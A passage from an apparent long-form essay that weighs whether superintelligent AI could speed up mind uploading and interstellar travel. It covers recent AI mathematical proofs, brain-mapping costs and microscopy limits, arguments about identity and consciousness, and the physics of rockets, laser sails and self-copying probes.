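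These results may soon be out of date. Owen and Bye think recent models do far better than those of a year ago would have done. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

In medicine, the delays come from physical testing. Rentosertib is a drug candidate for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. The company says it went from looking for a target to having a candidate in about 18 months, including some laboratory work. It then had to test the candidate in animals, healthy volunteers and finally patients. The first trial results in patients appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, more than four years after the company picked the molecule.

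In that trial, 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out about 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 people, and only larger and longer trials can show whether the drug works. If the AI's design work and the laboratory work had both been instant, the time needed to reach this stage would have fallen by only about a quarter.

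Robots can shorten some of this work. In 2023 a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that an automated laboratory had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, with AI choosing the recipes and interpreting the results. Checking those results took people months. In 2024 other chemists who had looked at the X-ray data concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. The software had apparently mistaken known compounds for new ones.

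### Why the proofs came first

The models did badly on Epoch's test even though they had no cells to grow or patients to recruit and needed only computing time, which Epoch supplied. Medicine's need for physical experiments, which mathematics doesn't share, therefore doesn't explain their results, though it fits the case of rentosertib well.

A better explanation is that a proof can be checked with little effort and near certainty. An agent can try thousands of arguments and discard the ones that fail, using only computing resources. AI companies also train their models on problems with automatically checkable answers, which gives the models a lot of practice at this kind of work. A training experiment returns a noisy score, so rerunning it could make a useless method look useful, whereas rechecking a false proof doesn't make it true. A clinical trial is noisier still, and each attempt takes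 months and puts people at risk.

A proof also needs an exact statement to prove. The Riemann hypothesis had one, and experts had agreed on the Lean version before Alpöge's proof existed. Nobody has defined as exactly what it would mean for a brain scan to preserve a person's memories. A superintelligence asked to achieve uploading would first have to work out, with the people who wanted it, what would count as success. Success in interstellar travel is easier to define, since a probe either sends back a signal from another star or doesn't, but checking takes at least as long as the voyage.

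### What this means for uploading and starflight

An optimist can reasonably say that the proofs support the claim that advanced AI will produce knowledge much faster than people do. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao said that proving the Riemann hypothesis would probably require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. He had also speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. The proof came within months, from a system that nobody would call a superintelligence based on its office work. Williams reports that Yudkowsky, who thinks a superintelligence would be dangerous, called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary". If AI at this level can help to settle a 167-year-old problem, it would be odd to assume that a far more capable machine would be unable to develop a theory of memory or design a fusion engine.

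It is less clear what kind of intelligence the proofs demonstrate. Fitting a hundred years of agent time into 88 hours is close to what Vinge called weakly superhuman intelligence, which thinks much as people do but faster. The Riemann proof might contain ideas that no human-like mind would have had, but mathematicians have barely begun to read it. Torres reports that Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found on a first look that the proof draws on large areas of existing number theory.

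Sceptics can answer that none of this tests their argument. Kelly said that thinking can't replace missing data, and a proof requires no data. Williams raises the possibility that this sort of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. Even a famous mathematical answer may change little in practice. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) wrote that settling the Navier–Stokes question would not radically change how people model weather or climate, because engineers already know well what their simulations can and can't do.

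How much the proofs should change someone's mind depends on which sceptic they started out agreeing with. Suppose that at the start of 2026 an optimist gave AI a 20% chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis that year. Someone who thought machines would never do original science might have said 1%, while a sceptic like Kelly, who also expects very capable AI, might have said 15%. A person evenly split between the optimist and the first sceptic should now be about 95% confident in the optimist. A person evenly split between the optimist and the second sceptic should be only about 57% confident. These numbers are invented, but there would be a gap between the two results with any reasonable choice of numbers.

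The proofs therefore make a superintelligence's scientific ability easier to believe in, but they are little evidence of how long it would wait for measurements and machinery. They should probably raise confidence in uploading somewhat more than in starflight. Parts of uploading resemble work AI already does well, such as writing software to trace neurons through brain images, where people can check a sample of the results by eye. A starship also needs a great deal of calculation, but most of the time would be spent building it and waiting for it to arrive.

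## What mind uploading needs besides intelligence

To upload a person, engineers would have to preserve the brain, slice it thinly or swell it in a gel, image every part of it, trace the wiring in the images, model how the neurons behave and run the model on a computer. A superintelligence could probably do the tracing almost by itself. It would have less influence over the earlier steps, in which people or robots handle fragile brain tissue and can work only as fast as chemistry and microscopes allow.

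In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) assess progress on this work in five species, from a roundworm to humans. A summary of their findings, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), says the main barrier is a shortage of good experimental data, "not hardware or algorithms". They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so some of the data may be missing only because few people have tried to collect it.

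Their report does not address whether an emulation would preserve its donor's personality, which is the point of uploading. Max Schons, who led the project, expects the first human emulations to be generic because they will combine data from many brains (Schons 2026, *Building Brains on a Computer*). His forecasts in the last two rows of this table assume that software will soon do nearly all the checking of the maps.

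| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped so far | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | All, first in 1986 | About $16,500 per neuron, or $5 million |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, but people were still correcting the map in late 2025 | About $100 per neuron |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | All | About $100 per neuron |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, mostly uncorrected | Low hundreds of millions of dollars for the first whole map |
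| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, mostly uncorrected | About $100 billion for the first whole map |

Mapping a human brain at $100 per neuron would cost $8.6 trillion. Schons's figure of $100 billion implies a little over $1 per neuron. His optimistic forecast for a complete human emulation is even lower, tens of billions of dollars by the late 2040s, so he must expect microscopes and storage to become cheaper too. He says the emulation could easily take 20 to 50 years longer.

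### Preserving and imaging a brain

Researchers preserve an animal's brain by killing the animal and pumping in chemicals that hold the brain's structure in place. A person who wanted to be uploaded this way would have to die before or during the procedure. The chemistry takes time, but the greater risk is that the process could destroy molecules that a faithful emulation needs. Nobody knows which molecules those are, and there would be no way to recover them.

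The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, too fine for an ordinary light microscope. Electron microscopes can image them but usually need very thin slices. At 30 nanometres per slice, a human brain 93 millimetres tall would yield about three million slices, and technicians would have to divide the brain into smaller blocks before slicing it. A fibre one millimetre long crosses more than 30,000 slices, and a few damaged slices in a row can make the fibre impossible to follow.

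Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue instead. Technicians soak it in a gel that swells in water, moving its parts far enough apart for a light microscope to distinguish them. If the tissue becomes 16 times as long in each direction, its volume grows 4,096-fold, so a 1.2-litre human brain would fill almost five cubic metres. One version of the process takes four to five days. A superintelligence might find a faster method, but the gel would still take time to set.

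Expansion also lets technicians stain particular proteins. Electron microscope images are grey and show little of a synapse's chemistry, which helps determine how strongly one neuron affects another.

The imaging itself is limited by equipment. The fastest electron microscopes use 91 beams at once and, allowing for downtime, record 100 to 200 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) per second. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that 20 of them running day and night would need about four years to image a mouse brain. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so it would take about 190,000 microscope-years. They also cite an estimate of 30,000 microscopes working for ten years, or 300,000 microscope-years, which is of the same order of magnitude.

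The images of one human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, more than a tenth of the world's digital storage in 2025. The report's online summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, gives half that figure, presumably because it counts one byte per voxel instead of two. Compression can shrink such images 128-fold, so storing them would be expensive but possible.

### Tracing the wiring

AI has so far helped most with tracing, in which software follows each neuron through the images. The software sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two together, and people have to find and correct these errors. This proofreading used to account for most of the cost. In 2023, the research charity Wellcome estimated that a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million to image and $7–21 billion to proofread. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit research organisation, says proofreading accounts for more than 95%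 of the total, though the figures it adapts from Wellcome give 86% to 95%.

In 2018, people tracing a sample of a fly's neurons spent about 11 hours on each. FlyWire, which mapped a whole female fly brain, reduced this to about 19 minutes by having people correct an AI's work. Mouse neurons are larger and more branched, and proofreading just the nearby branches of one could still take 40 hours.

In 2025, Google released PATHFINDER, an AI system that has learned what real neurons look like and rejects implausible joins. It reportedly made proofreading 84 times faster on high-quality images. Dividing Wellcome's $7–21 billion estimate for proofreading by 84 gives $83–250 million, about the cost of the imaging. The saving could be smaller on worse images.

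Even this would not be enough for a human brain. Schons gives PATHFINDER's speed as about 67,200 cubic microns per hour. If these are hours of human work, proofreading a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours. A human brain would take about 18 billion hours, or nine million people working full-time for a year. But proofreading needs no laboratory, so a superintelligence could probably eliminate the remaining human work.

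E11 Bio is trying to make the tracing easier. Its method causes each neuron to make a random combination of 18 proteins, which serves as a barcode. Software can then match two pieces of a neuron even if the stretch between them is missing. In mouse tissue, automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with this method as with a single-colour one. However, a virus has to deliver the genes for the proteins, and only living neurons can make them, so the method would be no use to people whose brains are already in storage.

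### What researchers can do with flies, worms and mice

Researchers now have a complete map of a female fly's brain and another of a male's brain and nerve cord. The male map, made by the Janelia research centre in Virginia with partners in Cambridge, covers about 166,000 neurons.

Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the report, and his colleagues used the female fly's wiring map to simulate more than 127,000 neurons. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, fires if they pass a threshold, and then resets. The team fitted only one number, the strength of a single synapse, adjusting it until stimulating the fly's sugar sensors produced a realistic response in a neuron that extends the mouthparts. The model then correctly predicted 91% of 164 experimental results, mostly about feeding and grooming. This is good evidence that a wiring map contains much of what a modeller needs to know.

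But most of the simulated brain stays silent unless stimulated, and its connections never change. The model also leaves out most of the chemical signals that alter how a whole brain behaves. As Schons points out, it doesn't fly, socialise, learn or sing. Eon Systems, in which Shiu owns shares, has a simulated fly that cannot learn either.

Critics of brain emulation often cite the roundworm. Researchers have had a map of its neural wiring for forty years, yet one of the best simulations reproduces only its zigzag crawling and basic responses to its surroundings. Schons replies that the problem is a lack of data. A worm twists so much as it crawls that nobody has recorded more than about half its neurons at once.

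The worm also shows that a wiring map is not enough to predict how signals travel between neurons. When researchers stimulated its neurons and watched how others responded, the signals often did not follow the paths predicted from the map, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. A superintelligence with only the map might have made the same wrong predictions.

Nobody has mapped or simulated a whole mouse brain. The MICrONS consortium recorded about 75,000 neurons in one cubic millimetre of a living mouse's visual cortex, 0.2% of the brain, and then imaged that tissue. The sample contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, but by January 2025 people had proofread only about 1,700 of the long fibres that carry neurons' signals. The next projects aim for ten cubic millimetres.

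Light microscopes may never be able to record the activity of a whole mouse brain, because tissue scatters light so much that they cannot pick out single cells more than about 1.5 millimetres down. Electrodes reach deeper but damage tissue, and in people a single probe has recorded only about 100 neurons at once. For large brains, modellers would therefore have to infer how each neuron behaves from its shape, connections and molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to learn how to do this in small animals, where they can measure both the structure and the behaviour of the same neurons. A superintelligence might be very good at working out how structure relates to behaviour, but somebody would have to make those measurements first.

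### Update rules

An emulation also needs update rules, which describe how neurons and their connections change over time, as in learning and memory. A destructive scan cannot show these rules because it records a single moment. Suppose it shows a connection with a strength of 5. One rule might raise this to 6 after a new experience, while another might leave it at 5. The scan fits both rules, and nobody can scan the same brain again later to see which was right. Scanning another brain later wouldn't help, because its connections would have been different to begin with.

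Zanichelli and colleagues say these rules may matter as much as the wiring. They compare a wiring map to a satellite picture of the world, when researchers want a video. Researchers still largely cannot track how neurons change shape reliably.

An emulation without update rules might talk about its donor's childhood but would not remember the conversation afterward. Something similar happened to Henry Molaison after a surgeon removed parts of his brain in 1953 to treat his epilepsy. He could still reason, talk and recall much of his earlier life, but he formed almost no lasting memories of new events.

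Slightly wrong rules could be harder to notice than missing ones, because their errors would build up slowly. If a rule strengthened connections by an extra 0.1% each day and nothing corrected it, they would be 44% too strong after a year. An upload might be indistinguishable from the donor on its first day and gradually become a different person.

Researchers can partly get around the single-moment problem by growing many similar neurons in dishes and stimulating them all in the same way. They then examine some after an hour, some after a day and some after a week. Each neuron provides one reading, and together the readings show change over time. But a dish lacks the hormones, sleep and stress that affect learning in a living brain.

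### Running the model

The computing is much closer to being ready. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips, running 65 to 119 times slower than real time. They had to guess the wiring from brain scans far too coarse to show individual neurons. The simulation therefore shows that computers can handle as many neurons as a human brain has, but it provides little evidence about whether the result would think like a human brain.

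Schons estimates that emulating a human brain with very simple model neurons would take about 20,000 graphics chips, fewer than the largest AI data centres already contain. The emulation would still run slowly, because the chips would spend most of their time moving data instead of calculating. More detailed neurons would need more computing power, and nobody yet knows how much detail an emulation needs.

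### How long it might take after human-level AI

According to a 2026 estimate, if AI at or above the human level did all the thinking, mind uploading would take at least six months if everything went well, and more realistically over a year. The author wrote the estimate with help from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which produced most of the appendices and much of their arithmetic.

The researchers who invented LICONN, an expansion microscopy method, imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres of mouse brain in 6.5 hours on an ordinary microscope. At that rate, a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years. A faster microscope called ExA-SPIM records 946 million voxels per second, compared with 17 million for LICONN. If LICONN ran at ExA-SPIM's speed, it would be 56 times faster, and 16,000 microscopes could scan a human brain in a year.

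| Method | Microscope-years for one human brain |
|---|---|
| Fastest electron microscopes | 190,000 |
| LICONN on an ordinary microscope | 900,000 |
| LICONN at ExA-SPIM's speed | 16,000 |
| LICONN at ExA-SPIM's speed, with 20 rounds of staining | 320,000 |

Both speeds match those in Zanichelli and colleagues' report, but nobody has built a microscope that combines ExA-SPIM's speed with LICONN's sharpness. In tissue expanded fourfold, ExA-SPIM resolves details about 250 nanometres across and 750 deep. Sixteenfold expansion would improve this to about 63 and 188 nanometres, while LICONN achieves 20 and 50. The estimate therefore depends on optics three to four times sharper than ExA-SPIM's and just as fast. Developers are working on a better lens, but expect it to resolve details 50 to 150 nanometres across.

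Two other figures are wrong. According to the estimate, 20 electron microscopes took four years to scan a mouse brain, but the report contains only a calculation that they could. The estimate also gives the expanded size of a one-millimetre block of tissue as about 16 centimetres on each side, but sixteenfold expansion would make it 16 millimetres. This error overstates the volume of gel a thousandfold, so correcting it makes the project look easier.

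At ExA-SPIM's price of $175,000–250,000 each, the microscopes would cost $2.8–4 billion, assuming optics that nobody has built yet. Schons estimates a far higher cost of $100 billion for a first human map, but he includes other costs, such as storage. He gets his figure by multiplying his forecast for a mouse by 1,000.

The estimate of 16,000 microscopes is also based on only one round of staining, which would show four to six kinds of molecule. Schons says modellers might need hundreds. Even 100 would take about 20 rounds, and the whole job would then take more microscope-years than it would with the fastest electron microscopes. AI might reduce the number of rounds, since LICONN's inventors have trained a model to predict where some proteins are from the structure alone.

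The six-month figure leaves almost no room for mistakes. Neurons for the update-rule experiments take one to three months to mature, and the author allows two months for each round of testing. A human scan would take another three months, even with 64,000 microscopes. These steps alone add up to six to eight months, unless simulations can replace some of the experiments. A two-month test also couldn't show whether an emulated mouse still remembered something a year later, unless the emulation ran faster than real time.

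The update rules are the greatest uncertainty. The author estimates that a million measurements on neurons would cost about $100 million and a hundred million measurements would cost $5–10 billion, but doesn't know how many measurements researchers would need. They might have to do this work only once, if people differ mainly in their wiring and share most of their update rules.

Several years therefore seems more likely than one. That would still be much sooner than Schons's late 2040s if powerful AI arrived soon, and sooner than Amodei's forecast implies. Schons doubts that AI's gains would multiply across dozens of sequential steps, but he is forecasting from today, while this estimate starts once AI can already do the researchers' thinking.

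### What a new way of scanning would change

A faster scanner, such as one that uses X-rays, could make these microscope counts irrelevant. X-rays pass through thick tissue, so technicians would not have to slice it so finely. SYNAPSE, a group of X-ray laboratories in the Asia-Pacific region, has imaged tissue at one cubic millimetre per minute and hopes to reach 12. At that speed, scanning a human brain would take about 70 days.

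SYNAPSE's images show details of about 300 nanometres, which is too coarse to resolve synapses. Expanding the brain sixteenfold first would improve this to about 19 nanometres, but would also leave 4,096 times as much tissue to scan. Scanning would then take almost 800 years instead of 70 days, unless the laboratories also built far more X-ray equipment.

A scanner that could image synapses while leaving the brain alive would let researchers scan the same brain repeatedly and watch its connections change. This would help them work out the rules governing those changes. They could also compare the emulation with its donor, who would still be alive to answer questions.

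The estimate's author doubts that even a superintelligence could invent such a scanner. Light scatters in tissue, magnetic resonance imaging is far too coarse, and the scanner would have to get an enormous amount of information out of the head without damaging the brain. These are good reasons to doubt that improving today's methods would be enough, but they do not rule out another method.

### Whether anyone could tell that it had worked

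Some kinds of success would be easy to test. Zanichelli and colleagues contrast a true emulation with a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the language model would probably invent an answer, while a true emulation would remember the event or say that it couldn't.

A donor could prepare for such a test by writing down private memories before the scan and sealing the record. If the upload were then asked 20 questions about those memories, each with four equally plausible answers, its chance of guessing them all correctly would be about one in a trillion. A perfect score would therefore be overwhelming evidence that the scan had captured those memories, provided nobody had leaked the answers.

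Personality is harder to test, but researchers could start with flies. Genetically identical flies have individual habits, such as a tendency to turn left or right, that last for days. If emulations of many flies mostly turned the same way as the original flies had, the scans would have preserved something individual. Friends and relatives could judge whether a human upload seemed like the person they knew. They would have to keep checking for months or years, since the effects of faulty update rules might appear only gradually.

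No such test would show whether the upload was conscious. If a copy reproduced everything the brain does but had no experiences, it would still say that it was awake and enjoying the music, because the processes that produced those words in the donor would produce them in the copy.

Chalmers offers an argument instead of a test. Suppose surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with electronic parts that do exactly the same job, so the person's behaviour never changes. If the fully electronic brain has no experiences, they must have either vanished with the replacement of one particular neuron or faded gradually. It would be strange for all experience to depend on a single neuron. If the experiences faded, someone halfway through would insist that colours looked as bright as ever while barely experiencing them, and would be badly wrong about their own mind without being otherwise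 confused. Chalmers finds both outcomes implausible and concludes that the experiences would probably survive.

Searle thought a patient's experiences might fade as electronic parts replaced his neurons. He imagined a patient who realises during the operation that he is going blind and tries to say so, but hears his own voice calmly describing what is in front of him. Chalmers has a good answer to this version. The electronic parts do exactly what the neurons did, so nothing in the brain could produce the patient's new, desperate thoughts. But a patient could also lose his experiences without having such thoughts, and Chalmers can only say that this seems unlikely. Asking the patient would not settle the matter, because he would say the same thing either way.

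Chalmers uses a similar argument about identity. If surgeons replaced 1% of a man's brain each month, he would presumably be the same man from one month to the next, and so still the same man after 100 months. The usual reply is that small changes can add up to a large one, just as removing grains of sand one at a time eventually leaves no heap, even though no single removal seems to make the difference.

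The argument also fits poorly with the method described here, which destroys the whole brain before anyone switches on the copy. Chalmers himself points out that if a scanner left the donor unharmed, most people would say the donor was still the original person and the upload was someone new. It is hard to see why killing the donor would make the upload the original person.

Because the scan would be a file, engineers could also run it twice. Both uploads would know what was in the envelope, and each would sincerely claim to be the donor. They would be two separate people from then on, so at most one could be right, and nobody could tell which by asking about the donor's past.

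## What interstellar travel needs besides intelligence

Engineers already know how to send a machine to another star, as long as nobody minds the wait. Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977, is leaving the solar system at about 17 kilometres per second. At that speed a spacecraft would need about 75,000 years to reach Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun, 4.25 light years away. Getting there within a human lifetime means going about a thousand times faster. How hard that is depends mostly on how much the spacecraft weighs and whether it has to stop:

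- A flyby probe shoots past the star, records what it can and sends the data home. It could weigh a few grams.
- A probe that stops and builds has to slow down, land on an asteroid or planet and make more machines from what it finds there.
- A crewed ship also has to stop, and it has to keep people alive until then. It would probably weigh thousands of tonnes.

### Fuel

A rocket moves forward by throwing exhaust backward, and it has to carry everything it throws. The rocket equation gives its mass at launch, m₀, for each unit of mass left when the fuel runs out, m₁:

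m₀ / m₁ = e^(Δv / vₑ)

Here Δv is the change in the rocket's speed, vₑ is the speed of the exhaust, and e is about 2.718. The best chemical rockets have an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres per second. To reach a tenth of the speed of light, or 30,000 kilometres per second, such a rocket would need a mass ratio of about e^6,660. That is a 1 followed by about 2,890 zeros, while the number of atoms in the observable universe is a 1 followed by about 80. A better engine design would hardly help, because the energy in chemical bonds limits the exhaust speed.

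Nuclear fuel releases millions of times more energy per kilogram. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimate exhaust speeds of 4% of light speed for fission, 8.4% for fusion and 57% for antimatter, which turns entirely into energy when it meets ordinary matter. These are generous figures for engines that nobody has built. Putting them into the version of the rocket equation that allows for relativity gives the following launch masses for each tonne that arrives:

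| Fuel | Fly past at 10% of light speed | Travel at 10%, then stop | Travel at 20%, then stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 10^2,900 tonnes | 10^5,800 tonnes | 10^11,700 tonnes |
| Fission | 13 tonnes | 160 tonnes | 27,000 tonnes |
| Fusion | 3.3 tonnes | 11 tonnes | 120 tonnes |
| Antimatter | 1.2 tonnes | 1.4 tonnes | 2 tonnes |

Stopping at the destination squares the ship's mass ratio (its fueled mass divided by its empty mass), because the ship must also accelerate the fuel it will use to brake. The resulting ratio looks manageable with fusion and easy with antimatter, but physicists have made only billionths of a gram of antimatter, and making it takes more energy than it releases.

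### Energy

A kilogram moving at a fifth of light speed has about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ joules of kinetic energy, regardless of how it is propelled. The formula is (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²), and at that speed γ is 1.0206. A ship of 1,000 tonnes, a little over twice the mass of the International Space Station, would have about 1.9 × 10²¹ joules. That is roughly three years of the world's present energy use, not counting the energy that goes into the exhaust or the fuel for stopping.

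At 1% of light speed, the same ship would carry about 1/400 as much energy, but it would take 425 years to reach Proxima Centauri. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, reports that the physicist Marc Millis estimated in 2010 that a slow ship for about 500 passengers could be ready by around 2200. That is sooner than he expected for a fast probe to Alpha Centauri, although the ship might not be able to reach another star.

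### Breakthrough Starshot

A spacecraft can avoid the limits of the rocket equation if its engine stays on Earth. In 2016 the billionaire Yuri Milner pledged $100 million towards Breakthrough Starshot, a plan to use lasers on Earth to push tiny probes to Alpha Centauri, the star system that includes Proxima. Scientific American's *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* describes a probe about as heavy as a paperclip, attached to a reflective sail. The lasers would shine 100 gigawatts on the sail for ten minutes, more than four times the capacity of China's Three Gorges Dam. The probe would then coast at a fifth of light speed and pass Alpha Centauri about 20 years later.

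James Benford, a physicist who led the project's sail team for several years, describes how the system would work in *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)* (2026). An array of 100 million small lasers would combine into a single beam. A satellite would shine its own laser down through the atmosphere so that the array could measure the turbulence and correct for it. The sail would be about five metres across and less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Fine patterns on its surface would deflect the light so that the sail moved back to the middle of the beam if it drifted.

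The probe has to be tiny because light pushes weakly. A beam of power P pushes a perfect mirror with a force of 2P/c, where c is the speed of light. For 100 gigawatts, that is about 670 newtons, roughly the weight of an adult. In ten minutes, this force could accelerate about seven grams to a fifth of light speed. A 1,000-tonne ship would need the same push for nearly 3,000 years to reach that speed, and no laser could stay focused on it for that long.

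Researchers have combined the beams of tens of lasers in a laboratory, and Benford puts the full array about five orders of magnitude beyond present technology in size and power. They have assembled sail material only at millimetre scale. Scientific American gives the current price of laser power as $100 per watt, so 100 gigawatts would cost $10 trillion. At the target price of one to five cents per watt, it would cost $1–5 billion. Benford thinks prices have to fall 100- to 1,000-fold, and hopes that demand from other industries, such as self-driving cars, will bring them down.

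The probe would then have to send its data back to Earth with a transmitter weighing no more than a few grams. The goal is to return 100 kilobytes, about the size of a small photograph, and Benford says that receiving it all may take decades. A 100-gigawatt laser could also serve as a weapon, so other countries would have to trust whoever controlled it. A superintelligence might design a better array, but that would not make other countries less worried about its use as a weapon.

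Starshot has been on hold since 2024. Scientific American calls it an abandoned plan, and several of the magazine's sources say that most of the $100 million never arrived. In *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)*, Benford replies that the first phase, which he estimates cost $25 million, was only meant to find out whether anything made the idea impossible, and that nothing did. He is defending his own work, but both accounts agree that researchers found no fatal flaw in the physics and that most of their solutions still need experiments. Centauri Dreams' *A Deeper Dive into the Proxima Centauri Swarm* (2026) reports that Marshall Eubanks's team still has funding for a related study of a swarm of tiny probes.

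### Slowing down

At a fifth of light speed, a Starshot probe would cover the distance between the Earth and the Sun in about 42 minutes, so it would have hardly any time to observe a planet and no way to land on one. A laser at the destination could slow later spacecraft, but the machines that built the laser would have to stop without one.

Armstrong and Sandberg propose launching a probe from a fixed installation, such as a laser or an electromagnetic gun, so that it carries fuel only for braking. To stop a 30-gram payload from half the speed of light, the probe would need a launch mass of about 79 grams with antimatter, 20 kilograms with fusion or 31 tonnes with fission. If the fission engine got half as much energy out of its fuel, the launch mass would rise to about 9,600 tonnes.

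They mention ways to brake that use less fuel, such as a magnetic sail that would drag against the destination galaxy's magnetic field, but leave these out to keep their assumptions conservative. If such a sail worked between stars, it could save far more mass than any improvement to the rocket. Better ideas might therefore solve the problem of braking, although somebody would still have to test the sail in space.

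### What better design could change

Reducing mass is probably the most valuable thing a superintelligence could do for starflight. In 1980 the engineer Robert Freitas designed a probe that could copy itself from material at its destination. Its copying machinery would have weighed 500 tonnes and taken 500 years to make a copy. Armstrong and Sandberg treat that mass as an upper limit and assume 30 grams, partly because an acorn weighing a gram can build an oak tree. At a fifth of light speed, Freitas's machinery would have about as much kinetic energy as the world uses in 18 months, while a 30-gram version would have about as much as Starshot's lasers would emit in nine minutes.

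Nobody knows how to build a 30-gram machine that can land on an asteroid and start a factory. An acorn can grow into an oak, but it has the advantage of soil, water and air. What we lack is mostly knowledge, and if a superintelligence could supply it, the energy needed would fall by a factor of about 17 million.

Designers can also trade speed for mass. Benford reports that the speed that minimizes cost is proportional to 1/m^(1/4), where m is the probe's mass. A probe that travelled half as fast could therefore be 16 times as heavy, with room for a much better transmitter, but it would take about 42 years to reach Proxima Centauri instead of 21.

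No design can change the speed of light or the kinetic energy of a kilogram at a given speed. Even at almost the speed of light, a probe would need more than four years to reach the nearest star, and its first signal would take just as long to return. Landymore (2026), in *Least Delusional AI Investor Said He's Saving Money to Buy Entire Galaxies*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner expected AI to open up the universe and planned to save money to buy galaxies. Light takes about 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. Travellers moving near light speed would experience much less time, but about 2.5 million years would still pass on Earth before they arrived.

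### Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for the universe

A 1,000-tonne starship would carry as much energy as the world uses in three years, but the Sun emits that much light in all directions in about five millionths of a second. Armstrong and Sandberg ask what a civilization could do if it captured much of the Sun's light.

They call their method exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics allows and future engineers could plausibly build. They assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that nature does, and that machines can automate any task people can perform. Together, these assumptions allow for machines that copy themselves, so a very large project can start small.

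The plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet and launch the material into orbit around the Sun, where it becomes more solar collectors. The collectors beam energy back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that turning rock into working collectors takes five years, that a third of the captured sunlight reaches Mercury as usable energy, and that a tenth of this energy goes into lifting material. On those assumptions, the machines take the whole planet apart in about 31 years, removing most of the mass in the last four.

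The finished swarm could then launch probes to every galaxy within reach. If the probes used fusion rockets to brake, this would require 1.5 billion of them, travelling at 80% of light speed. By the paper's estimate, launching them would use about six hours of the Sun's output. This assumes a 30-gram payload. With 500-tonne payloads, the launches would take 754 to 11,400 years, depending on the type of rocket.

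A trip to one nearby star would need only a tiny fraction of this. At the same efficiency, about 33 square kilometres of collectors near Mercury would supply 100 gigawatts continuously. Starshot's lasers would emit that much power for only ten minutes. Self-copying machines could therefore solve the energy problem and much of the cost problem.

The paper gives weaker support to the claim that this would happen soon. Armstrong and Sandberg suppose that AI and self-copying machines will become available over the next few millennia, and say that estimating when is much harder than showing that physics allows it. A superintelligence might shorten the wait for the first working machine, but the 31 years start only after that. They consist largely of five-year cycles of digging, processing and moving rock, which faster thinking would shorten only if it produced faster machinery.

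### Sending uploads instead of bodies

A crewed ship is heavy mainly because it has to keep bodies alive. Passengers who travelled as uploads would weigh almost nothing. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that 100 terabytes would describe the connections in one brain. At that size, one gram of diamond that stored data in its individual atoms could hold uploads of about 60 million people.

The aerospace engineer Andreas Hein has described several ways to send uploaded minds to other stars. The simplest is to send a single ship carrying stored minds and machines that can build a colony. The minds could stay switched off until they arrived, which would save energy and spare them the voyage. A safer option is to send the machines first and the minds once the colony is ready. Alternatively, the machines could build a receiver, and the minds could follow as a laser signal at the speed of light. Hein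 also considers wormholes, which would be faster still if they existed and were usable.

For the laser version, Hein supposes that describing a brain down to its molecules would take between 10²² and 10²⁷ bits, and that the link could carry 3 × 10¹⁹ bits per second. He says sending one person would take between an hour and ten years, but his figures give about six minutes to one year. Such a link would be far faster than anything the Starshot team hopes to achieve, but a transmitter on Earth could be as large as people chose to make it, and the machines at the other end could build a large receiver.

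Uploading would remove most of the extra difficulty of sending people, but it requires a second technology that nobody has. All of Hein's missions also need machines that can copy themselves and facilities that can grow human bodies for the uploads to move into, though an upload willing to live in a robot would not need a body. The first ship would still have to cross the distance and stop, so a crewed mission using uploads would be about as hard as sending a probe that stops and builds.

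### When to leave

A ship that leaves today may arrive after a faster one that leaves later. A. E. van Vogt used the idea in a 1944 story about travellers who take 500 years to reach Alpha Centauri and find that people who left after them have already settled there. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, calculated how long to wait before leaving.

Suppose the trip would take τ years at today's speed, and the attainable speed grows by a fraction g each year. A ship that leaves after t years arrives after a total of

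t + τe^(−gt)

years. Waiting one more year costs a year but shortens the trip by g times its current length. The two balance when the trip takes 1/g years, so a ship that leaves at that moment arrives before any other. If speed grows by 1.4% a year, the best time to leave is when the trip takes about 71 years. People should leave for nearby stars sooner than for distant ones, because the trip shrinks to 71 years sooner.

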